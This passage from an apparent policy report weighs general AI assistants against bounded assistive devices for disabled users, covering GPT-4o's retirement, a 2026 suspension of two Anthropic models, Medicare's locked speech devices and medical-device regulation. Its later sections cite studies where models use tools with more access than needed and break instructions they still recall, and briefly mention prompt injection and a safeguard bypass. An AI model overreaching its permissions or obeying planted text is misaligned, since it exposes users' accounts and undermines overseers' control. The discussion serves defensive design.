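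The *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) provides the only substantial figures on disabled users. Duchesne and Xu both belong to the campaign to keep the model, and they recruited respondents through the campaign's hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Of 362 respondents with a disability or health condition, 65 per cent said GPT-4o was a significant or essential accessibility aid. Among those still using it, 90 per cent had looked for an alternative for this purpose, and 95 per cent of those who looked had found nothing adequate.

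The 95 per cent figure is almost certainly too high for disabled users in general, because people who found a good replacement had little reason to follow a hashtag for saving the old model. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that their sample is self-selected. Their comparison of the model's benefits with those of antidepressants goes too far, because drug trials assign treatments at random, whereas these respondents were recalling how they had felt before they started using a chatbot. The survey and its follow-up both ended before the model was retired, so they record people's fears about the retirement rather than its effects.

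The survey is more useful for suggesting why a newer model may not suit everyone. Of 78 autistic respondents, 54 per cent valued GPT-4o's predictable patterns of interaction, which reduced their mental effort. For them, almost any change of model has a drawback, even if the new one gives better answers. Clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Fortune (2026) that some neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. The survey has little data on other disabilities. Only 62 respondents used voice regularly, about six of them because motor or visual limitations made text difficult.

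Many users complained that the later models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes this, based on a clinical comparison of GPT generations. The paper also suggests that the protests may express grief over a broken attachment more than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Both could be true of the same person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its answers. They had to relearn these things whether or not the new model was as warm. Wu concludes from 61,846 posts about the campaign that a technical successor does not necessarily replace the old model effectively for the people who used it.

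OpenAI made some of its changes for safety reasons. It had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users too much, and it wanted to reduce unhealthy emotional reliance. Disabled people may still lose useful help when a company fixes a real problem for other users. In the survey, 55 per cent of current users with a condition said that the switching between models had left them without necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35 per cent of those without one. The same sampling problem applies to these figures.

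### Two models withdrawn overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a rule on who may receive a technology. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

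Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that this had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been unavailable for about 440 hours, two and a half times as long as the four-link chain would be down in a year.

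Nobody appears to have documented an effect on disabled users. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an access product built on Fable 5 could have continued if its developers had prepared a substitute. One way to prepare might be to run the product on several models, as Envision's glasses do, though users might notice that the substitute answered differently.

The episode shows that a general model can disappear for reasons unrelated to access, and faster than any user could arrange an alternative. A related restriction followed two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and delayed a broad launch until July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration has not published, so it is unclear which models they cover. In the Center for American Progress'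 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts when a government restricts a model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

These restrictions applied to the most advanced models, which are rarely needed to read a label. An access product can avoid the restrictions by using an older model, but suppliers tend to retire older models first. An offline reader that stores its software on the device has neither problem.

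### Small suppliers and large ones

A specialist firm has a strong reason to look after disabled customers because they are its only customers. It may charge them a great deal, as OrCam does for the MyEye Pro, and still run out of money. Second Sight had to support a complicated device for a few hundred people. A large company can afford to keep a small service going but may see little reason to. Microsoft, for example, closed Soundscape even though it was not short of money.

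OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use a service each day. A large firm can treat that as too few to justify keeping a product, although a specialist firm would be very glad to have that many customers.

| Product | Notice to users | What still worked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Argus II | Production ended with a promise of support; no notice of the layoffs | The implant, until a part failed |
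| Soundscape | About eight months | Nothing in Microsoft's app, but volunteers replaced it |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | None in August 2025; 15 days in 2026 | Newer models in the same service |
| Fable 5 | None | Anthropic's other models |

A larger supplier may still be the better choice for someone who most fears having to change products. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five specialist firms has a 5 per cent chance of closing its product in any year, and that a large company has a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing its assistant. Over five years, a person with five specialist tools has a 72 per cent chance of losing at least one, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all five. A person with the assistant has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, and otherwise loses nothing.

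Which risk is worse depends on how hard each product is to replace. Losing the only speech device that suits a person's movements is far more serious than losing one of four reading apps, even if every other tool still works. The 2 per cent figure covers only the withdrawal of the whole assistant. Suppliers replace the model inside it much more often, so a person whose assistant is never withdrawn may still have to adjust several times to an assistant that behaves differently.

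In these cases, neither narrow nor general devices are better in every respect. The Argus II kept working without its maker, although nobody else could support it. Other people could rebuild Soundscape after it stopped working. A device that runs locally gives its owner time to find a replacement, and published code or standard parts make a replacement more likely to exist. Narrow tools can more easily have both advantages because they are smaller, but the Argus II shows that a narrow function does not guarantee both.

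### Falling back on skills and people

A person who loses a device may return to a cane, a braille label, a neighbour or a professional captioner. These alternatives can deteriorate while the device is working, because people may get out of practice and services may lose customers.

Soundscape's users had some protection when the app was withdrawn. TechSpot reported that it was meant to supplement a cane or guide dog. People who lost the app therefore still had their main mobility aid. NCBI credited the app with helping people make mental maps and choose their own routes. Someone who learned a town's layout that way may remember it without the app, and may remember more than someone whose app gave an instruction at each corner. No published research seems to have tested this with Soundscape's users.

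Human help was also part of the fallback. When Microsoft announced the closure, NCBI invited users to ask it for mobility support. Argus II users had depended on Second Sight's own rehabilitation staff, who lost their jobs in the same layoffs that ended the company's other support. A human service is a much better backup if someone other than the device's supplier runs it.

There appears to be no good evidence yet on whether automatic captions and AI readers are reducing the supply of human captioners and readers, or on how much skill disabled users lose by relying on AI. The concern about supply is plausible, though. Suppose a college needs 100 hours of captions a week and employs five captioners for 20 hours each. If it moves 80 hours to an automatic service, it may keep only one captioner. If the service then fails for a week, that captioner can still cover only 20 hours, and the college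 may not find four others at short notice.

That loss would matter even while the automatic service was working, since most caption users in the American Foundation for the Blind survey thought human-made captions were better. But hardly anyone books a captioner for a family dinner or a chat in a shop, so automatic captions replace almost no human captioners there. A deaf person who loses automatic captions in those settings is no worse off than before the captions existed, except for having got used to them.

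If skills and services do decline, leaving a device becomes harder over time, even when the device has not changed. Someone who could have gone back to a human reader in the first year may not have one by the fifth, and the supplier can then worsen its terms further before that person leaves.

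## What happened when Medicare paid only for single-purpose speech devices?

Funders can also decide what a device does. Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, began routinely covering speech-generating devices in 2001, but only if they were "dedicated" to speech. Makers met this condition by selling ordinary computers with most of their functions locked. The full rule lasted until 2015, and part of it is still in force.

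### Why the law favoured narrow devices

Medicare can pay only for things that fit a category in its governing law. Speech devices come under durable medical equipment, along with wheelchairs and hospital beds. Wilson, Kaiser and Duggirala (2015), in *Speech Generating Devices*, explain the test on behalf of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The equipment must:

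1. withstand repeated use
2. have an expected life of at least three years, if Medicare classified it after the start of 2012
3. mainly and customarily serve a medical purpose
4. generally be of no use to someone without an illness or injury
5. be suitable for use at home.

A speech-only device passes this test because people who can talk have no use for it, while a laptop fails because healthy people want laptops too.

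Until 2001, Medicare treated even single-purpose speech devices as "convenience items". *History of Medicare SGD Funding Topics*, from USSAAC, the American branch of an international society for such devices, reports that officials could find no record of why. From 1993 to the end of 2000, only about two dozen people got Medicare to pay, each by appealing to a judge, which took two to three years on average. In 2001, under the new rule, Medicare bought 754 devices, so even a narrow definition was a great improvement.

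The 2001 text excluded any device "capable of running software for purposes other than for speech generation", such as word processing. Medicare would pay for speech software on a computer the patient already owned, but not for the computer.

### A lock with a key

Several makers had built their speech devices from ordinary computers, which the new rule excluded. The makers altered these computers to run only the speech software, which users could exit only by switching the machine off. Medicare officials watched a demonstration and agreed in a letter of 4 May 2001 to cover computers "modified to run only AAC software". AAC stands for augmentative and alternative communication, which means methods that supplement or replace speech. Kurlander (2014), a lawyer writing for makers, speech therapists and patient groups, quotes the letter.

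According to Golinker (2014), a lawyer who helped negotiate the 2001 policy, Medicare bought the locked device, which became the user's property on delivery. The user could then pay the maker less than $100 to unlock email, the web and other programs. Golinker says Medicare staff knew about this and compared it to putting headlights on a wheelchair, which was fine as long as Medicare did not have to pay for them.

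Many devices could also operate a telephone, lights and doors without being unlocked, so in practice the rule restricted users less than its wording suggests. Medicare staff accepted these functions because people who can use their hands rarely need such controls.

The share of users who unlocked their devices varied enormously, according to figures that Golinker collected.

| Group | Devices unlocked |
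|---|---|
| Lingraphica customers | About 2.5% |
| Prentke Romich customers | About 9% |
| Forbes Rehabilitation Services customers | 12% |
| Tobii-ATI customers, 2011 | About 21% |
| 119 respondents to an advocates' survey, 2014 | 54% |
| 64 people with ALS, 2001 to 2008 | 81% |

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. It can take away a person's speech and the use of their hands while leaving them able to compose long emails. A stroke that damages a person's ability to use language may make email difficult as well as speech, which could explain part of the variation. Some people may also have left their devices locked because they did not know they had a choice.

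### The attempt to take away the key

On 27 February 2014 Medicare's contractors published a "coverage reminder", to take effect on 1 September, according to a protest letter from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA, 2014). They later postponed it to 1 December. The revised version, Noridian's *Coverage Reminder* (2014), ruled out devices that their makers could unlock and devices with wireless communication or control of the home.

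The contractors presented this as the existing rule. KFF Health News' *Medicare Changes Could Limit Patient Access To ALS Communication Tools* quotes a CMS spokesman as saying they were checking that devices "comply with our coverage rules and the Medicare law". Their reading had some basis, because a computer with a removable lock can still run other software. But Medicare had approved these devices for 13 years, and unlocking them cost it nothing. *Medicare Coverage of Speech Generating Devices (SGD)*, a notice from the ALS Association, objected that the ban would apply even to people who paid for the extra functions themselves and owned the device.

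Medicare made matters worse in April 2014, when it began renting each device for 13 months before the user became its owner, so nobody with a new device could unlock it for over a year. Most people with ALS die within a few years of diagnosis (Moeller, 2015, *As they lay dying*), so some would never own their device. Medicare also stopped paying the rent when a user entered a hospital, nursing home or hospice programme. Meanwhile, contractors had begun rejecting claims for eye trackers, which let people select words by looking at them.

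Moeller reports that Medicare had approved an eye-controlled device for Rick, a 58-year-old Kentucky man with ALS. The day before it was due, his wife mentioned that he was about to start hospice care at home, and the maker's representative told her they would have to send it back. It sat unused for four weeks before the company collected it. A charity founded by Steve Gleason, a former American football player with ALS, bought the same unit for $12,000 and returned it to Rick four days after it was taken away.

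About 200 members of Congress signed a letter of concern. On 6 November 2014 CMS withdrew the reminder and began to reconsider the 2001 rule, as KFF Health News' *ALS Patients Win Fight Over Medicare Reimbursement For Speech Devices* reported. But the rental rule remained, so Tobii Dynavox, the largest maker of eye-controlled devices, was still shipping only locked ones in May 2015. Advocates told Moeller that senior officials wrongly believed the withdrawal had solved the problem.

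The *Steve Gleason Act of 2015* (2015), which became law on 30 July 2015, required Medicare to cover eye trackers for people with a medical need from January 2016 and lifted the rental rule for three years from October 2015. The House of Representatives included a permanent version in a funding package in 2018, according to *Cassidy's Steve Gleason Act Moves Forward in House* (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, 2018).

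### The rule since 2015

CMS received 2,290 comments on its plan to reconsider the rule. It published a proposal on 29 April 2015 and a final decision on 29 July, which took effect immediately. Wilson and colleagues called the requirement for a dedicated device "overly restrictive". Under the new text, National Coverage Determination 50.1, a device qualifies if its only user has a severe speech impairment and uses it mainly to generate speech (CMS's *Speech Generating Devices* (2015)).

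Medicare now also covers the ability to send emails, texts and phone messages. Wilson and colleagues reasoned that a person in unbearable pain needs to tell a carer about it just as much when the carer is out of the room. The Autistic Self-Advocacy Network (2015) had called the proposal "a significant improvement".

CMS still refused to pay for internet service, games, document software, home controls or video calls, so users have to pay for these themselves. CMS argued that video is unnecessary because a written or phone message conveys the same words. Words are enough for a shopping list, but a doctor on a video call can also see that a patient is struggling to breathe.

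| Policy | Computer-based speech devices | Email | Control of lights and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 to 2014 | Covered if locked | User could pay to unlock it | Allowed |
| 2014 reminder, withdrawn before its start date | Not covered if anyone could unlock them | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Since July 2015 | Covered if mainly for speech | Covered | At the user's expense |

The national text has not changed since then, although CGS Medicare's *LCD and Policy Article Revisions Summary for October 30, 2025* (2025) lists speech devices among the local policies that Medicare's contractors revised. CMS's current guidance for suppliers, also called *Speech Generating Devices*, still excludes ordinary tablets, phones and laptops. Although Medicare has widened its definition of speech, a maker that builds a speech device on tablet hardware must still design it to work only as a speech device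 when first issued.

Private insurers have similar rules. Cigna's *Medical Coverage Policy*, in force since January 2026, excludes tablets "not dedicated to the sole purpose of communication".

### What narrowness bought

The main benefit of covering only single-purpose speech devices was legal. These devices had an obvious medical purpose, so Medicare could pay for them without also having to buy computers for people who simply wanted one.

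Whether the lock saved money is much less clear. Medicare bought about 3,000 speech devices in 2012, and Moeller cites advocates' estimate of $20 million a year in claims, or about one dollar in every 30,000 that Medicare spent. Users already needed a severe speech impairment, a therapist's assessment and a doctor's prescription. Golinker says audits found no misuse, though he was arguing for broader coverage. CMS now estimates that $2.6 million, or 18.1 per cent, of its spending on speech devices is improper, but its example is a claim with an incomplete medical assessment, which a lock would not prevent.

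Paying only for single-purpose devices may even have raised Medicare's costs. KFF Health News put the price of a basic speech device at around $4,000 in 2014, of which Medicare paid 80 per cent, or $3,200. If a tablet and speech app together cost $800 (an invented figure), Medicare's share would be $640, and it would save $2,560 on each person who chose the tablet instead. Covering tablets would then raise Medicare's total spending only if it brought in more than four new claimants for each person who made that choice. Some commenters told CMS that tablets were cheaper and that certain patients preferred them. Wilson and colleagues did not dispute this, but replied that tablets did not meet the legal definition.

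Golinker also argues that dedicated devices are durable, loud enough for noisy places, easy to mount on a wheelchair and ready to use on arrival. He gives no test results, but these are plausible benefits of good hardware and support. The lock provides none of them, since it only blocks functions such as email.

### What it cost

The lock did the most harm to people who could not easily switch to another device. Someone who speaks through a locked device but has working hands can send an email from a phone, while a person who can move only their eyes would need a second computer with its own eye tracker, and a carer to swap the two.

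In a 2014 survey by Golinker's group, 113 of 222 people with Medicare-funded devices used them to control things at home, 100 of them at least daily. Another 56 never did, and the rest did not know or did not answer. The 2014 reminder would have excluded devices with this function, even though the function did not add to what Medicare paid. Kathleen Holt of the Center for Medicare Advocacy told KFF Health News about a man with ALS who was alone on his porch when a boy began throwing rocks at him. The man couldn't call for help because his device had no internet or phone access.

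The rule also gave makers a reason to make it harder for users to switch devices. Golinker explained how makers stopped their eye trackers from controlling any other device, to show that Medicare was not paying for general computer equipment. One company wired the tracker permanently into the speech device, and another used a connector that fitted nothing else. Others used standard USB plugs but did not give users the software needed to run the tracker on another computer. A user who wanted to change speech devices might have to replace a working eye tracker as well.

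People who prefer a tablet must still pay for accessories themselves, because Medicare does not cover accessories for devices that it does not cover. In 2014, additions such as eye tracking could raise the total price from $4,000 to $15,000 or more. A user pays $2,200 for $11,000 of additions if Medicare covers them, but the full $11,000 if they are for a tablet. Medicare helps pay for speech software on a tablet, but the software is of little use to someone who cannot touch the screen.

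### Would tablets have worked as well?

The dispute produced no good evidence on whether people communicate better with a dedicated device or with a tablet running the same software. CMS based its decision on a legal definition, and the advocates mostly wanted to keep dedicated devices and be allowed to unlock them.

A fair trial would give dedicated-device users and tablet users the same software, assessment and training. Comparing existing users would be misleading, because Medicare requires a therapist's assessment and a training plan for a dedicated device, while anyone can download an app without either. If more tablet users gave up, the cause might be the lack of training.

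Reliability also depends on how quickly a broken device can be repaired or replaced. Suppose a dedicated device breaks once in three years and takes four weeks to repair, while a tablet breaks every year but can be replaced in two days. Over the three years, the dedicated device's user would spend 28 days without a working device, and the tablet's user would spend six. These figures are invented, and a tablet that needs a special mount or complicated setup could take much longer to replace. A trial should count days without a working device as well as breakages.

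Distraction is a reasonable worry, especially for a child who would rather play games than practise speaking. In the survey of 222 users, speech remained the main use of the devices, which suggests that extra functions did not generally displace it. But the survey did not compare the same people with locked and unlocked devices. The older research on abandonment supports letting users choose, since people more often gave up devices they had little say in choosing.

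### A funder's limit and a user's limit

Medicare required the lock so that a computer would fit a spending category. It did not claim that email made the devices dangerous or less accurate. A user might want the same lock for safety, perhaps to keep strangers' messages off the device they speak with. That user could judge whether the protection was worth the inconvenience, and remove the lock if it wasn't.

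Between 2001 and 2014, Medicare refused to pay for extra functions on speech devices, but users could decide whether to add them. The 2014 reminder would have taken away that decision, even though the lock itself worked as before. The harm done by Medicare's rule is therefore a good argument against letting a funder impose a permanent lock, but not against tools with limited functions in general.

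The comparison with AI assistants is limited because Medicare's lock covered a known set of ordinary programs. A user who paid to unlock email knew what they were getting, and a maker could check that email would not open on a locked device. Nobody can make a similar list of a general assistant's functions. Even a device sold only for speech could now contain a general language model that suggests phrases, so buyers would learn little from a label such as "dedicated" about what the software could do.

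Restricting an AI assistant could bring a safety benefit that Medicare's lock hardly offered. Unlocking an email program in 2001 gave the user another way to write to people, but giving an AI agent access to email also exposes it to prompt injection. Restricting an assistant would also be harder. The makers of speech devices could block a word processor without changing the speech software. In an assistant, the same model may read out a medicine label and advise on the dose, so there is no separate advice program to lock.

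## Can a general assistant be limited enough to depend on?

A maker cannot easily lock part of a general model, but it can set limits around the model, such as which pictures reach it, which programs it can operate and when it can change. A product limited this way might still do much of what a general assistant can, while giving its user some of the protection of a bounded tool.

### Permissions and instructions

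A company that wants its glasses never to send an email can put that rule in the instructions that accompany every question, or it can build the glasses without any connection to the wearer's email account. The second method works even if the model makes a mistake or a prompt injection misleads it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has no access to email while it does a calculation, so planted text cannot make it send an email at that stage.

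Models often follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with eleven models, using instructions about style and format, such as avoiding pronouns. When the simulated user gave one instruction at the start, accuracy in following it fell by an average of 26 per cent by the last turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven, lost up to 12 per cent in the simpler tests. The others were open models, so the strongest current models probably do better. Accuracy recovered whenever the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, which suggests that developers could slow the decline by repeating an instruction with every question.

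Repetition may not be enough, though, because models can break instructions that they still recall. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), they did so in conversations of only six turns, which filled at most 6.3 per cent of the text that a model can take in at once. Even a small failure rate adds up for someone who uses an assistant all day. If a user asks 20 questions a day, an assistant that follows an instruction 99 per cent of the time would break it about 73 times a year.

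Models also tend to use more access than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six programs that could do the job, three of which had wider powers than necessary. For a question about the user's calendar, for example, a model could choose a program that reads only the calendar or one that also opens emails and files. Six models used a program with unnecessary powers in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The best three, including GPT-5.2, did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

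Connection errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose an over-powerful program straight away in five tasks, but in 13 after one narrower program had failed and in 35 after two had. A phone with a weak signal produces errors like these every day. Written instructions to prefer narrow programs helped less once failures began. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, and one model that had become much better at refusing them chose over-powerful programs more often than before. Training aimed at this problem worked better, but the only way to prevent these choices entirely is to leave the over-powerful programs out.

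Permissions cannot prevent every harm. An assistant can state a wrong dose or answer an exam question using only its speaker, which a reading device can't do without. To guard against these harms, the maker has to rely on instructions and training, or switch off the general model and use OCR to read the text.

### Who controls each limit

Eight limits could make a general assistant easier to depend on. Most of them last only as long as the maker is willing to keep them.

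| Limit | Who enforces it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The operating system and the maker's software | The owner, by granting more access, or the maker |
| Processing on the device | The maker, though anyone can test it by cutting the connection | The maker, through an update |
| Camera shutter or tamper-proof light | The hardware | The wearer, by opening the shutter, or someone who takes the frame apart |
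| Restricted mode | The maker's software, with court or exam staff holding the code | The maker, or anyone who has the code |
| Consent for each new function | The maker, under pressure from regulators | The maker, by changing its terms |
| Frozen version with notice | The maker, if a contract binds it | The maker, or a government that orders a withdrawal |
| Exportable settings | The maker | The maker, or rivals that do not accept the file |
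| Offline fallback | Software stored on the device | The maker, through an update |

Least privilege prevents a misled agent from reaching accounts that its task does not require. An agent that fills in a benefits form might have access only to one website and two documents its user picked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer controls, such as checking the recipient or the amount before each action and hiding data that the model does not need. It also proposes that designers measure the actions these controls wrongly refuse and the burden they place on users, as well as the attacks they stop. If a system wrongly blocks 2 per cent of steps (an invented figure), a task of 30 steps has a 45 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. Clearing each one could take a switch user a minute or more.

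The rule is hardest to apply to the agents that people with motor disabilities need most. An agent that operates a whole screen has very broad permission, because it can click on anything the open program allows. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) acknowledges that fine-grained controls do not always suit agents for computers, browsers and phones. Narrower agents, each built for one website, would be safer, but users would have no agent for websites that nobody had built one for.

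Processing pictures on the device keeps them away from the company and removes the dependence on its servers, but it requires a smaller model. The small Qwen model that copied clean English pages about as accurately as ordinary OCR has around four billion parameters, which would take up about 2 gigabytes if a phone stored each one in four bits. A good phone can handle that, although compressing a model so far may add errors, and a small model will have less success with a cluttered street or a crumpled leaflet.

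A physical shutter prevents all photography while it is closed. A guard can see it and a blind wearer can feel it, so neither has to trust the maker. But it stops the glasses from reading anything, it leaves the microphone on, and a person who cannot use their hands cannot slide it. A motor could slide it, but then software would control the shutter. A recording light has almost no drawbacks for the wearer, but it prevents only secret filming. The light is hardest to defeat if the camera draws power through the same circuit, so that disabling the light also disables the camera.

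For courts and exams, a restricted mode could read text aloud and do nothing else. It would be trustworthy only if it switched off the general model and the wireless connection. A mode that relied on instructing the model not to answer exam questions would fail whenever the model did not follow the instruction. With the general model off, the tool could not help candidates with diagrams, which OCR cannot describe, so the exam board would still have to provide that help another way.

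### Limits on what can change

Requiring the owner's consent for each new function prevents a reading device from becoming something else without the owner's knowledge. The old functions must keep working if the owner refuses, or a blind owner who depends on them has little choice. The requests must also work with a screen reader and be rare enough that people read them. The owner's consent doesn't protect bystanders, whose faces a new function may process.

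Freezing an assistant's version stops its behaviour from changing overnight, which matters to people who have learned how it works, but it also preserves the assistant's faults. Suppose the old model misreads 4 per cent of labels, the new one misreads 2 per cent, and a person reads 30 labels a month. Over six months, the frozen version would make about three or four more errors. The person might accept that to keep a familiar style of answer, but they need the figures to decide. Suppliers should not promise never to change anything, because they may have to fix a security hole at once. For most updates, it would be enough to give users advance notice, a trial period with both versions and a way to return to the old one.

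Exportable settings make it easier to switch products and don't reduce access. But a file containing a person's medicines, regular routes and friends' faces needs protection, and it is useless if no competing product can open it. A speech-device user who exported their vocabulary would also still have to learn a new layout.

If the connection fails, a simple offline OCR reader on the same phone or glasses could take over. It should sound different from the assistant so that the user can tell exact text from a summary. This fallback takes up storage, does less than the full service, and helps only people who have practised with it. It doesn't help if the device breaks.

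### Tools that blind people made for themselves

People can use a general system to make many bounded tools instead of limiting one assistant. Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026) tried this with a phone app called ProgramAT, described in *Bespoke Visual Assistance*. The user describes a tool in ordinary language, and GitHub Copilot, an AI agent that writes code, builds it. Each tool takes pictures from the phone's camera and responds with speech, tones or vibration. Five blind or low-vision people made 37 tools over two months and went through 68 rounds of changes.

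All five participants co-wrote the paper and were comfortable with technology. Two were doctoral students, two were engineers and one taught assistive technology. The study is therefore better evidence of what skilled people can achieve than of how most blind people would fare.

The participants' first tools met practical needs, such as finding ingredients in a kitchen. Later ones included a checker for chess moves and a finder for a plush dog named Waffle. The participants especially valued tools with no commercial equivalent, such as one that identified an approaching Uber and another that described people's hand gestures. The man who made the gesture tool could have asked a sighted person instead, but said that "realistically, I'm not gonna do that". Another participant could already sort her post with Be My AI, but her own tool made it much easier to get through a pile.

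Failures had three main causes. One was that some tools needed a function ProgramAT lacked. For example, ProgramAT deletes each picture after use to protect privacy, so a tool meant to keep its user walking in a straight line could not compare the view with an earlier one. Another was that the underlying model was not good enough. A door finder could tell whether the hinges were visible but could not reliably work out which way the door opened, and a Braille reader made up its translation.

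The third cause was conflicting instructions. One participant wanted to hear where food was on a plate as clock positions, but ProgramAT's standing instructions allowed only the upper half of the clock. That limit makes sense for walking directions, because the lower half is behind the user, but not for a plate. Another participant liked his car finder and asked only for more speed. Copilot replaced the general model with a faster, narrower one, and the tool became very inaccurate.

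The participants tested their tools mainly on things they already knew. The mail sorter's creator began with a few letters whose contents she knew, partly to check that it followed her rules about private information. When a tool failed, some participants tried the same job in ChatGPT to find out whether the model or the program was at fault. One built a tool that checked conditions such as the lighting before answering. These methods are sensible, but a short test can miss a serious fault. Even after 20 correct answers in a row, the error rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The study relied on participants' experience and reviews of the code, and did not measure how often the finished tools were wrong.

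No one is clearly responsible for maintaining tools made with ProgramAT. Their creators can ask Copilot for repairs, but one participant wondered what people without programming experience would do when repeated requests did not work. ProgramAT also depends on paid servers, paid AI models and Copilot subscriptions. If Google withdrew the model that the mail sorter uses, the tool could fail even though its own code had not changed.

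Sharing tools would spread the work. Eight of the 37 tools overlapped with another participant's, and several participants wanted to exchange them, though someone would then have to deal with faults in other people's tools. ProgramAT's code is public, as Soundscape's was, so volunteers could maintain it. ProgramAT also separates tools under development from finished ones, so people can experiment without disturbing a tool they rely on. Seehorn and colleagues recommend running small models on the phone, which would lower costs and reduce dependence on outside companies.

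### Why medical-device law fits assistants badly

Medical-device law already has a way to approve products for limited uses. A manufacturer states the device's intended purpose, including who should use it, and regulators judge the evidence against that purpose. Testers can then see what to test, and buyers can see what the approval covers.

A bounded access tool fits this system easily. European Union guidance gives an app that turns selected symbols into speech as an example of a class I device, the lowest-risk class, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11 (Class I), 2025-6 (AI Act), Free Q&A*. If the app has 500 symbols, testers can check them all, but they cannot check every input to an assistant that accepts any photograph and any question. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised that methods for software with "bounded inputs and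 fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

A stated purpose also limits a general model less than it limits ordinary software. The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, warns in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* that a manufacturer's intention does not always determine a language model's output, especially without safeguards. For example, a customer could ask an assistant sold only for reading labels whether to take another tablet, and it might answer.

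The law can also leave the broadest products outside its scope. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that in the EU, a general tool such as ChatGPT does not become a medical device just because people use it for medical questions. Classification generally depends on the maker's intended purpose. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* describes the resulting gap, in which companies disclaim medical advice in their terms of service while consumers use the products for diagnosis and treatment and bear nearly all the risk of errors. A firm that promised to read prescriptions accurately might attract more regulation than one that made no specific promises.

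The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to hospital patient wristbands on 2 July 2026. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* describes the case as important for AI companies. The law firm Sidley explains that the wristbands were not medical devices, partly because the supplier sold them blank, so they had no specific medical purpose. A general assistant is blank in much the same sense until somebody asks it about a dose, although the court was not ruling on AI.

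In a discussion paper, the FDA suggests judging generative AI by how far it goes from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The first criterion is close to the distinction between tools and agents. But Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering a higher risk rating for some measurements and diagnostic results that only inform, because users often cannot verify them. The same reasoning would apply to a dose read aloud to someone who cannot see the label.

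Two of the paper's other ideas would suit access products. Regulators would test the finished product instead of the model inside it, so they would take into account the limits set by its maker. A manufacturer could also agree in advance which changes it may make, in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that EU and British rules likewise require controlled changes. Such a plan is a more flexible version of a freeze, but it also depends on the model's supplier, and the FDA has asked how manufacturers can detect and respond to a supplier's changes.

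In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should set a pass mark when a device's answers vary. Setting one is easier for a limited assistant, because a label states one dose and the device reads it either correctly or incorrectly. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Complaints would be a poor way to monitor a device that reads for blind people, who may never discover its errors. The paper also suggests that experts regularly check a sample of pictures and answers, which would catch more errors but would need the users' consent.

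None of this is policy yet, because the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. RAPS reported in *GenAI* that the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice by November. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal policy to take months or years and notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

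The EU is also still working out how its AI Act will apply. Its draft guidelines give intended purpose an important role in determining which systems count as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A disabled person who wants a general assistant for reading prescriptions therefore cannot count on either regulator to approve one soon.

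### Three tasks compared

The best kind of device depends on the task. The table scores three kinds from 1 (poor for the user) to 3 (good). A high score for permissions means the device needs few of them. The scores are judgements, not measurements. The limited assistants are designs that a company could build, not existing products.

| Task and device | Range | Detectable error | Permissions | Offline use | Ease of replacement |
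|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescription:** offline OCR reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Prescription:** general assistant | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Prescription:** limited assistant | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Road:** signal-reading app on the phone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Road:** general assistant | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
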